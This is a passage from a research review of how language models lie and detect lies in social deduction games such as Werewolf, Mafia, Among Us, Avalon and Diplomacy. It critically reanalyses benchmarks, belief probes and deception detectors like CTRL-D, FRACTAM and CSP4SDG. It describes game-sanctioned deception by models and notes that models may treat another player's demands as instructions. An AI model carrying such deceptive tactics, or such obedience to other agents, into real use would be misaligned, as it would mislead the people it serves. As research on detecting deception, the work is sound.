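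Chance also matters more. To reduce variation when comparing models at Diplomacy, Duffy and colleagues had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of the same opponent, which cost between $15 and $250 per model. The top six still scored between 38.1 and 41.2 points, with margins of about three points either way, so the test couldn't reliably rank them. Using the same opponent throughout also limits what the scores mean. Kimi-K2 was aggressive towards weak opponents and much more restrained against strong ones, and a test with only weak opponents would have shown only the aggression.

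Duffy and colleagues also combined recorded and live play. They saved a game at an important moment and had live players replay the next phase between 30 and 120 times, which took about an eightieth of the computation needed for the same number of full games. Researchers could test detectors in the same way, by stopping a game just before a suspect speaks and letting each detector question the suspect from there. All the detectors would start with the same evidence, and the suspect would respond to their questions. But one phase is too short to include a change of aim that takes several seasons, such as Austria's decision to turn on Italy.

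## Where language models fail over a whole game

A villager who votes out the wrong player may have made any of several mistakes. Suppose that Anna, a wolf, says on the first day that she trusts Ben, and on the second that she has suspected him from the start. To use this against her, a villager has to

1. remember what Anna said on the first day;
2. notice that it conflicts with what she says now;
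3. conclude that she is more likely to be a wolf;
4. hold that belief with the right confidence, since villagers contradict themselves too; and
5. vote accordingly.

A single score for a whole game, like MISID's score for hidden intent, doesn't show which step failed. Some researchers therefore use belief probes, where they ask a model during a game what it believes, without making the questions part of the game.

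### Remembering and noticing contradictions

Models often misstate what they did earlier in a game. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, measured this in AmongUs-X, a text version of Among Us that records every player's movements. Players with no notes from earlier turns made false claims about their own movements, such as mentioning rooms they had never visited, at a rate of 59.8% per meeting. Players who wrote notes in their own words did no better, at 64.5%. When players instead filled in a fixed form after each turn, listing the rooms they had visited and the players they had seen, the rate fell to 7.8%.

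Part of this improvement came from a filter that rejected statements about rooms the speaker hadn't visited. With the filter off, crewmates made such errors in 26.3% of their statements, so most of the improvement probably came from the form. The errors matter for recognising liars, because a crewmate who is wrong about where they were may accuse an honest player of lying about it.

AmongUs-X doesn't test whether models notice contradictions, because the simulator does this for them. It compares claims about locations with its own records and adds "LIE DETECTED" or "CONFIRMED" to the listeners' prompts. Evidence about this ability is mostly anecdotal. For example, *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Werewolf game in which a model played the witch, who learns whom the wolves attacked at night and can save that player. The witch saved a villager but then believed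 a werewolf who claimed to have been the victim. The model had the information it needed to catch the lie, but one case can't show whether it lost track of the night's events or failed to connect them with the claim. A proper test would plant a contradiction in one of two otherwise identical transcripts and compare the model's answers.

### Forming a belief about roles

In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) built a version of Mafia for seven language-model players that lets researchers question them after every public statement. The software copies each living player's conversation, adds a question to the copy and records the answer. Researchers might ask the player to guess everyone's role, with a confidence for each guess, or to rank the other players from most to least suspicious. The game then continues from the original conversation, so the question and answer cannot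 affect what the player does next.

To check this, Karpov and colleagues ran 120 games with probes and 120 without. The mafia won 84 of the games with probes and 89 of those without. The difference could easily be chance, but an effect of up to 15 percentage points is also consistent with the data.

The researchers analysed three sets of games in detail:

| | DeepSeek, main set | DeepSeek, second set | GPT-4o-mini |
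|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 30 | 10 | 74 |
| Mafia members identified in round 2 | 62.5% | 65.4% | 30.1% |
| Average confidence of confident guesses | 89.6% | 85.6% | 86.5% |
| Confident guesses that were right | 61.4% | 57.7% | 49.0% |
| Votes for the player's stated top suspect | 176 of 204 | 28 of 47 | 452 of 456 |

In the main set, players answered "unknown" to 92% of questions about roles during the introductions, which was sensible because nobody had done anything yet. By round 2 they identified most of the mafia. Only 20 of the 30 games lasted that long, so the two results don't cover the same set of games.

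Crewmates in AmongUs-X state the probability that each other player is an impostor, once before a meeting's discussion and again after it. Mirakhor scores these beliefs as

detection score = 1 − average of (stated probability − truth)²

where the truth is 1 for an impostor and 0 for a crewmate. A perfect score is 1, but a player who has learned nothing can also score quite high. In a game with four crewmates and two impostors, for example, two of the five players facing a crewmate are impostors. A crewmate who gives all five a probability of 40% scores 0.76.

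The last column of this table gives the equivalent score for each type of game before anyone has died. The other figures are averages for 21 models, each playing against copies of itself.

| Crewmates and impostors | Games won by the crew | Detection score | Score from team sizes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 93.5% | 0.871 | 0.813 |
| 5 and 1 | 92.3% | 0.883 | 0.840 |
| 4 and 2 | 45.6% | 0.749 | 0.760 |
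| 5 and 2 | 65.2% | 0.776 | 0.778 |

Mirakhor concludes that "detection is solved", but this is at best true of games with one impostor. With two, the models' beliefs were about as accurate as if they had learned nothing, even with the simulator pointing out lies. The models may have picked up some real evidence and then lost the benefit by being too sure of themselves, since the score penalises confident mistakes heavily. (A death changes the baseline only slightly. In the games with two impostors, it falls to 0.75 or 0.76 once a crewmate has died.)

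Newer models did only somewhat better. Across all four types of game, the average baseline was 0.80. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.857, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.836 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.824.

### Confidence in a belief

When players in MafiaScope were confident in a guess, they were wrong far more often than their stated confidence implied. In the main set, they made 722 guesses with a confidence of at least 80%. Their confidence in these guesses averaged 89.6%, but only 61.4% were right. Some of these errors may be harmless, because a player who mistakes the doctor for an ordinary villager still identifies the correct side. Even so, a player this overconfident will treat a weak suspicion as a good reason to vote.

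The players also overestimated how often others suspected them. They predicted suspicion 1,105 times, but the other players' answers showed it in only 420 cases.

Some of the early answers are so unstable that they barely count as beliefs. Karpov and colleagues returned to nine saved moments and asked for a suspicion ranking five times at each. The top suspect differed in 42 of the 90 pairs of answers from the same moment. It was the same in all 30 pairs from discussions and votes, but differed in 12 of the 20 from second-round nights and 30 of the 40 from introductions, when players had little evidence. A single answer from the introductions may therefore be close to a random pick.

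AmongUs-X seems to give the opposite result, but its result is about calibration, which doesn't require being able to identify the impostors. When different models played each other, their stated probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the players they rated 70% likely to be impostors were impostors. In the game above, a crewmate who gives all five opponents a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated, even though those ratings don't distinguish impostors from crewmates.

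Calibration was also worse when models played copies of themselves. Typical errors were 5 to 11 percentage points for stated probabilities, and 22 to 42 points for probabilities that Mirakhor calculated from how strongly a model favoured "yes" over "no" as its next word. Mirakhor attributes the larger errors to small samples, but each model made up to 9,000 predictions, and with that many, chance alone would produce an average error of only a point or two.

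Models can be overconfident even when nobody lies to them. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested models on a chess variant with no conversation, in which players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50% likely to be royal, and only one of them was.

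The sample is biased because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the one the opponent most needs to protect. But a good player would allow for this when estimating the probability. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite may also be an extreme case, since it was the worst calibrated of 15 models in an earlier comparison.

### From belief to action

In MafiaScope's main set, players voted for the player they had just ranked most suspicious 86% of the time, compared with 23.5% for a random choice. GPT-4o-mini did so in 99% of votes but identified only 30% of the mafia in round 2, so it failed mainly because it suspected the wrong players.

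The gap between a player's beliefs and actions can look larger or smaller depending on which question a researcher asks. In one game, a player named Bailey guessed with 75% confidence that Gray was a villager, but at the same moment ranked Gray as the most suspicious player. Bailey then voted for Gray, who was innocent. The vote matched the ranking but contradicted the role guess. Gray's vote was harder to explain, because Gray had correctly identified Logan as mafia and thought Bailey was a villager, but voted for Bailey.

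*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on a belief supplied to them. In 1,080 nine-player games of Werewolf, a separate program estimated each player's role from events such as claims, votes and deaths. When all the players could see these estimates, their actions matched the program's top suspect only 21% of the time.

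That figure includes the wolves, who already know who the wolves are and rarely want to act on it. When only the villagers' side saw the estimates, the match was 37%. The villagers had some reason to be sceptical, because the top suspect was a wolf only 49% of the time, against roughly 37.5% for a random pick. In another pair of tests, a more forceful instruction to follow the program raised the match from 25% to 28% but did not improve the villagers' results.

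A failure to use a belief is easier to isolate in short stories than in games. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, used SimpleToM, a test that asks what a character knows and then what the character will do. A model might recognise that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a carton is sour, but still predict that she will put it back on the shelf. Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour.

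Each question had two possible answers, so 28.9% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. The model must have favoured the wrong answer, perhaps because it predicted what someone who knew all the facts would do. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2%, which suggests that much of the failure came from not using information it could already produce. The wolves in the Jester study who voted out the Jester despite a warning may have had a similar problem.

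The gap between recognition and application varied widely between tests. On OpenToM, another set of stories, the three models in the study scored at most 8.5 percentage points higher on recognition, and one scored slightly lower. All three were small, at about 20 billion parameters or fewer, so the gap on SimpleToM may be a different size for larger models.

### Telling lies and catching them

Researchers often say that language models are better at lying than at catching lies. They often cite *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025). *WOLF* reports that werewolves in its games lied in 31% of turns and that other players judged statements with 52% accuracy. Joshi, for example, cites both figures.

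Neither figure matches the detailed results. After each statement, the speaker privately reported whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. Werewolves marked 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive, which is 76%, not 31%. The counts of right and wrong judgements give an accuracy of 57%, not 52%. The paper reports 100 games and 7,320 statements, but its table of roles contains only 324 statements, or ten games at the reported average of 32.4 statements per game.

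Even the corrected figures are weak evidence about lying. Villagers marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, nearly as many as the werewolves did, apparently because they counted hedging and cautious omissions. Always answering "deceptive" would have been right 72% of the time, while the players were right 57% of the time. The players called 57% of the deceptive statements deceptive and 44% of the honest ones, a ratio of only about 1.3. People judging strangers do roughly as poorly.

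Agarwal and colleagues' results also show that listeners flagged omissions more often than outright inventions. On average, 57.5% of listeners flagged an omission, 51.4% flagged an honest statement and 40.1% flagged an invention. The paper concludes the opposite, that listeners miss omissions and notice inventions.

AmongUs-X suggests that models are bad at deceiving. Mirakhor measured how much crewmates' suspicion of an impostor fell during a discussion. The result was negative for all 21 models, between −0.005 and −0.167, so discussion on average made crewmates more suspicious. Mirakhor concludes that impostors won games without successfully deceiving anyone.

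This conclusion is too strong. The crewmates share evidence during a discussion, so suspicion of the impostor would probably rise even if the impostor said nothing. An impostor whose lies keep the rise to 10 percentage points, when it would otherwise have been 30, has deceived the crewmates quite well but still gets a negative score. Models that are good at detection also had to deceive equally good detectors when they played against themselves.

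The design may have made lying harder too. The simulator gave impostors a false alibi after a kill, but it also checked players' claims about where they had been. If the check wasn't limited to what each listener could have seen, it would have exposed those alibis.

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared 35 games of Mafia they ran between copies of GPT-4o with 28 human games from an earlier dataset. GPT-4-Turbo read each game up to the end of a given day, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and guessed which two players were mafia.

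| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mafia member correct | 52.3% (chance 37.8%) | 58.6% (chance 40.3%) |
| Both correct | 8.1% (chance 2.2%) | 12.6% (chance 2.6%) |
| Average length of a game | About 29,500 words | About 430 words |

Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people, because mafia members were harder to find when models played them. But with so few games, the gap of six percentage points could easily be chance, especially since the averages include each game once for every day it lasted. The order reversed on the fourth day, when GPT-4-Turbo found at least one mafia member in 78% of GPT-4o games and 62.5% of human ones.

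The games also differ far too much in length for a fair comparison. GPT-4-Turbo did at least as well when given 430 words from people as when given nearly 70 times as many from GPT-4o. People may reveal more per word, or a long transcript may make the useful parts harder to find.

GPT-4-Turbo improved as the games went on, reaching 69% in GPT-4o games by the third day. Some of this improvement required no insight into deception. The mafia kill only bystanders at night, so by the third day two of the ten players are obviously innocent. A random choice among the other eight would include at least one mafia member 46% of the time.

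### Judgement at chosen moments

Another way to test models is to stop a human game at an important moment and ask what a player should do next. Song and colleagues took more than 80 games from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf contest, and wrote questions from the viewpoint of the best player on the winning side. The model gets the public record up to that moment and chooses from nine options. The correct answer is based on what the player did.

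The questions fall into five types. The table gives the scores of the best model, the worst model and GPT-5. Random guessing would score 11%.

| Type of question | What the model must judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role inference | Who the other players really are | 62.0% | 51.6% | 28.2% |
| Strategic judgement | Which action most helps its side | 76.9% | 65.7% | 38.4% |
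| Deception reasoning | How to spot a lie or keep one up | 69.5% | 52.5% | 23.3% |
| Persuasive statements | What to say to win others over | 87.7% | 79.5% | 34.6% |
| Counterfactual trade-off | What a different choice would gain or risk | 63.7% | 52.1% | 33.9% |

Most models were much better at choosing something persuasive to say than at working out who was lying. GPT-5-nano's average of 31.7% is nearly three times the score for guessing, though Song and colleagues describe it as close to random.

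Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead may be partly an artefact, because Song and colleagues used it to write the questions and the wrong options. They also asked models to pick out the opposing team, and scored the answers against the real roles. Gemini came fifth of 15, with 56.1%, and GPT-5 came first, with 61.6%.

The questions test choosing a move as well as recognising intent. In the example that Song and colleagues print, the player is a wolf, and the right answer is a way of secretly telling a partner what to do. The questions also count a winning player's choice as the right answer, though it may not have been the only good one.

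In a further experiment, Song and colleagues rewrote the players' speeches as neutral summaries. This improved the decisions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 by nearly 7%, but lowered their scores on the nine-option questions by about 5%. The researchers suspect that models sometimes treat another player's demand, such as "vote out player 10", as an instruction to follow.

In Secret Hitler, a liberal majority tries to stop a secret team of fascists, and everyone votes yes or no on each proposed government. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B agreed with expert human players on 59.7% of votes, while simple rule-based programs agreed on 86.7%. Since these programs don't need to interpret what anyone says, most of the experts' votes must have followed from the state of the game. Llama was therefore missing something more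 basic than subtle signs of deception. Asking models to reason step by step or keep notes didn't help, and lowered the fascists' win rates by up to 23.2%.

### What a win rate can show

Many comparisons of models rely on win rates, or on ratings calculated from them. Mirakhor tested what such ratings measure by having 20 models play 6,798 games of AmongUs-X against one another (of 8,718 in total), and comparing each model's ratings with eight measures of its play. Besides detection and deception, these cover

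- how far a speaker shifts the group's votes;
- how much a listener's beliefs change during a meeting;
- whether a team agrees on whom to vote for;
- whether players' claims about their location are true;
- whether teammates coordinate without talking privately; and
- how well players combine progress with staying alive.

Crewmates' ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with detection skill. Impostors' ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with success at lowering suspicion, and 0.47 with the measure that combines kills and survival. This makes sense because an impostor can win by killing efficiently or surviving until time runs out, without persuading anyone.

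With only 20 models, though, a correlation of 0.22 has a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.60, so the ratings may track deception moderately well or not at all. The deception measure is itself flawed, and a better one might correlate more strongly with winning. The correlation for detection is also less robust than it looks, since it fell to between 0.44 and 0.48 when Mirakhor used two more sophisticated rating systems.

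Crewmates can also win without recognising an impostor if they finish their tasks, which is how they got nearly all of their victories in the Minecraft experiments. Win rates also depend on the opponent. When each model played against itself, GPT-5.4's crew won 63% of games and Qwen3-32B's won 78%, although GPT-5.4 had the higher detection score. GPT-5.4's crew may have lost more often because it faced better impostors.

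In Mafia, where the villagers have no tasks to finish, a win rate is more useful when compared with the rate expected from random voting. MafiaScope's games have two mafia members among the six players alive at the first vote. If the mafia win once they make up half of the survivors, Migdał's formula gives the villagers an 8% chance of winning by voting at random. They won 28% of the 240 test games, so they probably had some information. That information may not have come from the conversation, because the villagers' side also includes a doctor and a sheriff, whose powers the formula ignores.

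A change in the win rate is harder to interpret, because it can have causes other than better recognition of wolves. In the study by Gao and colleagues, showing the program's estimates to everyone raised the villagers' win rate from 20.5% to 39.0%. Showing them only to the villagers' side raised it to 25.3%, while showing them only to the wolves raised it to 31.3%. Better recognition by villagers can't explain the wolves-only result, since those villagers saw no estimates. The longer prompt may have made the wolves play worse, but Gao and colleagues leave the cause open.

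Win rates can also hide differences between decisions. Karpov and colleagues chose eight moments at which a player on the villagers' side had voted for an innocent person. They replayed each moment with 20 versions of the player's speech, including the original, covering a range of votes. The villagers won only 9 of the 160 resulting games. A player who recognised the mafia at one of these moments would usually have lost anyway, and the win rate would not show that they had recognised it.

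Kaggle Game Arena, a public competition between models, had added Werewolf by early 2026. As Joshi points out, it ranks models by the outcomes of games and doesn't measure their beliefs about players' roles. Its rankings can't show whether a winning model recognised the wolves. The newest models with published belief scores appear to be those in AmongUs-X, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are several releases behind the best models of December 2026. It is therefore unknown whether current models still struggle to find two impostors who can cover for each other.

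## Methods that combine evidence across turns

A villager in a social deduction game may forget what another player said on the first day, or remember it but give it too much weight. Some methods address forgetting by finding earlier statements and passing them to a language model. Others address the weighting problem by calculating probabilities outside the model. One method, made for Diplomacy, works out what each side stands to gain from an offer.

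### Retrieving facts and writing out the evidence

FRACTAM, which Lin and colleagues propose in the same paper as MISID, gives a language model a selection of facts from the game and makes it reason from them in writing. It has three steps:

1. A model that can process video and sound describes each one separately, under a prompt that allows only physical facts. The descriptions join the transcript, so everything is now text. Lin and colleagues separate the face from the words because they think models otherwise invent expressions to match what a player says.
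2. A search compares the current turn with all the earlier ones and selects the most relevant.
3. A reasoning model links the selected facts to the current turn in an explicit chain of evidence, and then answers from that chain.

The search ranks the earlier facts twice, once by shared words and once by similarity of meaning, and combines the two ranks:

score = w₁ / (c + rank by words) + w₂ / (c + rank by meaning)

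Suppose both weights are 1 and the constant c is 60, a common choice. A fact ranked first by words and third by meaning then scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. A fact ranked tenth on both lists scores 0.029, which beats the 0.026 for a fact ranked first on one list and fortieth on the other. A second model then reads each leading candidate alongside the current turn and keeps the best few.

When Anna says that she has suspected Ben from the start, this search should find her earlier statement that she trusted him, because both are about Ben. It is less likely to find that Anna always votes last, which may matter more, because that isn't similar to her new statement in wording or meaning.

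FRACTAM raised the average hidden-intent score of ten text models from 34.22 to 42.79. Their average identity score rose from 45.05% to 53.31%, and their lie-detection score rose from 44.25% to 49.89%, below the 55.3% they would get by always answering "truth". GPT-5.1 gained the most on hidden intent, rising from 36.46 to 52.83. Grok-4-Fast's hidden-intent score fell from 40.85 to 40.01, and its score for explaining lies fell from 50.65 to 45.10.

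Some of the average gain may come from MISID's scoring rule rather than better reasoning about intent. MISID caps the hidden-intent score when a model misjudges whether a player is lying or which side the player is on, so better answers to those questions raise the score even if the explanations are no better. If the cap were 20 and the judge gave every explanation 60, the rise in lie detection alone could add about 2.3 points.

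The two sets of scores may not come from the same test. All ten hidden-intent scores without FRACTAM could each be an average of 26 whole-number marks. Only two of the ten scores with FRACTAM could be, which is about what chance would produce. Lin and colleagues may have used different items, which could have been easier, or averaged several runs.

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, also has no ablation experiment, which would remove one part of the method at a time. The text models already had written descriptions of the players' behaviour before FRACTAM was applied, so most of the gain presumably comes from the search or the chain of evidence, but nobody can tell which. Asking the models to write out their reasoning, without any search, might have worked just as well.

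An agent can keep an organised record as the game goes on instead of searching the past at every turn. *Revac* (Arya, Anish and Ranjan, 2026) describes a Mafia-playing agent that keeps a written profile of each player and a graph of who has accused, defended or voted against whom. In one game, two players claimed to be the detective and two claimed to be the doctor. One of the claimed doctors said he had protected one of the claimed detectives. The agent treated this as a suspicious defence and correctly concluded that the two were mafia partners.

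The agent won the open division of the social deduction track at MindGames 2025, a competition between AI agents, with a rating of 13.9 against 7.8 for the runner-up. But the winning version also chose a tone for each message, so the win doesn't show how much the record helped. In a very small test of 13 cases, adding the record raised the share of roles identified from 74% to 78% with GPT-5 and from 62% to 74% with GPT-5 mini. Mafia members who knew about the graph could hide their partnership by accusing each other.

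### Ruling out assignments of roles

CSP4SDG, the program that Xu and colleagues tested on Avalon and Mafia, uses a language model only to read. GPT-4.1 mini turns the record of a game into constraints, which are conditions that an assignment of roles might meet. There are four kinds:

- Evidence fixes a role. The victim of a night attack in Mafia, for example, must be a bystander.
- A phenomenon narrows the possibilities. If a quest fails, at least one member of the team is evil.
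- An assertion is a definite claim, such as "I am Percival" or "Anna is evil".
- A hypothesis is a weaker sign, such as a vague suspicion or a vote against a team.

Evidence and phenomena are hard constraints, so the program discards any assignment that breaks one. Assertions and hypotheses are soft constraints, so they only change an assignment's score.

Suppose Anna, Ben, Clara, David and Ella are playing a game in which two of them are evil. There are ten possible pairs. Anna and Ben go on a quest and it fails, which rules out the three pairs that include neither of them. Clara and David go on the next quest, and it fails too. Only four pairs now fit: Anna and Clara, Anna and David, Ben and Clara, or Ben and David. Ella must be good, although she has not gone on a quest and may not have said a word. Each of the others has a 50% chance of being evil.

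The program then scores each remaining assignment:

score = 10,000ᵃ × (1 + h)

Here a is the number of assertions that would be true under that assignment, and h is the total weight of the true hypotheses. Dividing each assignment's score by the sum of all scores gives its probability. If Ella voices a slight suspicion of Anna, with a weight of 0.2, the two pairs that include Anna score 1.2 and the other two score 1, so the probability that Anna is evil rises to 55%.

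But if Ben says "Anna is evil", the probability rises to 99.99%, which is a serious flaw. Ben would accuse Anna if he were good, because he would know that she had sabotaged their quest, and also if he were evil, to save himself. His accusation is therefore almost worthless as evidence, but the formula doesn't account for who is speaking. Xu and colleagues prove that weighting assertions this heavily is almost the same as treating them as facts, provided that they are all true, which they won't be in a game about deception.

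The preferred way of weighting hypotheses has a similar problem. It sets each hypothesis's weight equal to its information gain, or how much it would reduce uncertainty about the roles. Information gain measures how specific a suspicion is, not how likely it is to be right, so a liar's precise accusations get more weight than an honest player's hedged ones.

Even so, the program does better than guessing, and by a larger margin than the published baseline would give. Xu and colleagues set that baseline at 27% for an outside observer of six-player Avalon. But two players share the role of servant and the other four roles are unique, so a guesser would give the true role a probability of 1/3 for each servant and 1/6 for each other player, an average of 22%. Over the 22% baseline, quest results add about 6 percentage points, and claims, votes and suspicions add another 6. Some of the gain from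 quest results comes from the end of the game, when a successful assassination reveals who Merlin and the Assassin are.

For Merlin, by contrast, the published baseline of 40% is too low. He knows his own role and which two players are evil, so the same calculation gives 61%. The program scored between 63% and 65% from his viewpoint, so it added little to what he already knew.

Xu and colleagues also tested the program on a large collection of Avalon games without chat. Adding votes and team choices to the quest results raised its score from 29.0% to 32.6% with six players and from 30.2% to 36.0% with nine, but lowered it from 27.8% to 25.8% with five and from 25.6% to 24.4% with eight. The extra evidence is apparently useful in some versions of the game and misleading in others.

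The program reliably retains facts. From the viewpoint of a mafia member, who already knows every role, it scored 100%, while the language model scored 59% to 67%. Larger models were no better at Avalon, though the newest ones Xu and colleagues tested date from 2025.

### Running estimates and flat beliefs

Gao and colleagues, whose audit of Werewolf agents appeared in July 2026, also calculated beliefs outside the language model, but their program updates them after every event. It keeps a probability for each role that each player might have, and changes it by the rule

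new log-odds = old log-odds + weight × direction × credibility

Adding to the log-odds has the same effect as multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio. The weight depends on the kind of event, the direction is positive if the event points towards that role, and the credibility is how much the observer trusts the source.

At the start of these games, a villager faces three wolves among eight other players, so each has a 37.5% chance of being a wolf. Suppose someone accuses Ben and the accusation has a weight of 1. The probability that Ben is a wolf rises to about 50% if the accuser's credibility is 0.5, but only to about 40% if it is 0.1. These numbers are invented for illustration; Gao and colleagues set theirs by hand rather than learning them from games. Unlike CSP4SDG, this rule can discount an accusation from someone the observer distrusts.

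The resulting beliefs often gave suspects similar probabilities of being a wolf. When only the villagers' side received these beliefs, the probabilities averaged only 4.3 percentage points higher for real wolves than for everyone else. At the start of a game, that gap would mean about 40% for each wolf and 36% for each innocent player.

A flat belief is correct when wolves and villagers say the same things, because the likelihood ratio is then 1, its logarithm is zero, and the program should add nothing. But a flat belief doesn't prove that the evidence was weak, because, as Gao and colleagues admit, their program may miss subtle language and long deceptions that an experienced player would notice.

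Gao and colleagues also tried a more forceful prompt, but it barely made agents follow these beliefs more often. The villagers' side won 36.2% of 80 games with this prompt and 41.2% of 80 games with the milder one, a difference well within the range of chance. The experiment shows that a stern instruction doesn't work, but it doesn't show what would happen if agents did follow the beliefs.

Following beliefs about who is guilty would make little difference when the top two suspects are at 40% and 39%. It could matter more when the gap is wide, which is why Gao and colleagues recommend it only when the beliefs are sharp.

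The estimates might also have helped by changing how witches used their poison. In 200 games without the estimates, witches poisoned 22 innocent players and 7 wolves. In 200 games with them, witches poisoned 4 innocent players and 7 wolves. The estimates seem to have made witches more cautious but no better at finding wolves.

Any long table of probabilities might make agents hesitate. That would fit the win rates, which oddly rose even when only the wolves saw the estimates. Gao and colleagues suggest testing this explanation by shuffling the estimates, so that the prompt looks the same but the numbers are useless. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When everyone saw the estimates, the villagers won 39.0% of games in the main comparison but only 30.0% in another 100 games with the same agents and more games running at once.

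### Offers that are too good to be true

Diplomacy has no secret roles to rule out, but a player can still ask who would profit from an offer. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector around this question, called CTRL-D. It translates a message into a formal proposal and then uses part of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, that estimates each player's future prospects after any set of moves. If Austria makes Italy an offer, the detector calculates three differences:

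- **Bait** is how much better Italy would do by accepting than by following its own plan, if Austria keeps its word.
- **Switch** is how much Italy would lose if it accepted and Austria broke its word.
- **Edge** is how much more Austria would gain from breaking its word if Italy accepted than if Italy followed its own plan.

In one example, Turkey is threatening Austria, which asks Italy to help defend Serbia. Italy would otherwise attack Vienna, and Austria could betray Italy by attacking Trieste. Italy stands to gain by agreeing (a bait of 0.054) but to lose more if Austria is lying (a switch of 0.102), and Austria would profit from the lie (an edge of 0.011). A small neural network uses these three numbers and a numerical summary of the message's wording to estimate the probability that the message is deceptive.

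Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the CTRL-D detector on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of them correctly, for a precision of 95% and a recall of 24%. The language model they compared it with caught more lies, but its precision was only 9.5%. Players would soon learn to ignore a program whose warnings are wrong nine times out of ten, but they might well stop and think after a warning from CTRL-D.

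Bait, switch and edge reveal a motive and an opportunity for betrayal, but loyal allies often have both. In the single false alarm, Germany advised Russia on a move and promised not to interfere. Germany kept its promise, even though it could have gained in the short term by breaking it.

The detector missed 61 lies. Of these, 41 contained no explicit proposal, so it had no offer to evaluate, and it mistranslated the other 20. When the researchers corrected those translations by hand, the detector caught only about five more lies, which raised recall to 30%.

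The 95% precision is also uncertain, because it is based on only 20 warnings and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. The training and test messages came from the same 12 games, so the part of the detector that reads the wording may have learned the habits of particular players. In a larger collection of online games, reviewers judged 73% of the flagged messages to be deceptive, but they relied largely on comparing promises with orders, which can make a change of mind look like a lie. The main results don't include a version without the three values, so it is unclear how much those values contribute.

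This detector would miss a player who waits before attacking, because it compares only what that player might do this turn. If Austria gives the promised support and attacks a year later, the proposal itself was honest.

### Training a model on tactics and beliefs

The methods so far pay little attention to how a speaker tries to influence the listener. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) presents 250 generated Avalon games and labels this directly. Each game is simplified, with three good players, two evil players and no special roles. One good player, the investigator, listens to the other four and tries to name the two evil players.

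The labels have two layers. Each statement by the other four is labelled with one of 37 tactics, which draw partly on Buller and Burgoon's theory of deception and a later version of McCornack's. The tactics form a grid, where one axis is how the statement relates to the truth, from openly sharing facts to asserting something false, and the other is the speaker's social goal, from helping the group to sabotaging someone. "Cherry-picking", for example, means framing the facts selectively to the speaker's advantage.

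The second layer is the investigator's reasoning after each round. For every player, the investigator writes the best innocent and best guilty explanations of their behaviour, chooses a level of suspicion, and states what that player believes. For strong suspects, the investigator also writes what those suspects want others to believe. In one game, a player deflects an accusation after a failed quest, and the investigator concludes that he hopes the uncertainty will delay a decision against him.

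Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. They scored it by the number of games in which it named both evil players and nobody else.

| Model | Games solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Guessing | About 4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6 or 12, depending on the prompt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
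| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |

Matching Claude Opus 5.5 is impressive for such a small model, but with 25 games a difference of two or three means little. Saad and colleagues also tried several versions, so the best one's lead over the others is partly luck.

On 20 games between people, the same version solved seven. The untrained model solved four with the same prompt and eight with the other prompt. Training improved the round-by-round guesses, raising that version's F1 score from 0.43 to 0.58, but it didn't reliably improve the final verdict.

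The way Saad and colleagues generated the dialogue helps explain the gap. They chose a tactic for each speaker and had a language model write a statement to match. Many tactics were available only to evil players and others only to good ones. About 86% of the 4,000 statements use one of these restricted tactics, so recognising the tactic is enough to identify the speaker's side. Human players aren't restricted in this way. An evil player who wants to seem good will share evidence, and a detector that has learned to associate shared evidence with honesty will classify them as good.

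The reference answers are also better than an investigator could expect to produce. They name the right pair in 233 of the 250 games, whereas choosing at random among the pairs consistent with the quest results would be right in about 81. Saad and colleagues attribute the difference to the dialogue. But they generated two answers for each round, and when both met the quality criteria (79% of the time), a model judge that knew the true roles picked the better one. Votes and team choices also depended on the players' roles, so they could provide evidence that the quest results don't.

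Training on these answers may also teach a model to copy the most recent verdict. Each training prompt included the reference answers from the previous two rounds, and repeating the most recent verdict would solve 18 of the 25 test games. In a real game, the earlier verdicts are the model's own, so copying them can make an early mistake last until the end.

### Fixed roles and open conversation

The methods differ greatly in how much they depend on information such as quest results and an official list of hidden roles, which a real negotiation does not have.

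| Method | What it needs in advance | Use in open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| FRACTAM | A record of the conversation | Possible without major changes |
| Revac's record | A list of interactions to track, such as accusations | Possible with a new list |
| CSP4SDG | Rules, a list of roles and the number of players with each | Not possible in its present form |
| Gao and colleagues' estimates | A list of roles and a weight for each kind of event | Possible with a list of aims and new weights |
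| CTRL-D | Possible moves and their value to each side | Possible only where offers have a measurable value |
| AVCORP's detector | Training games with known sides | Possible for the tactics, but not for the verdict |

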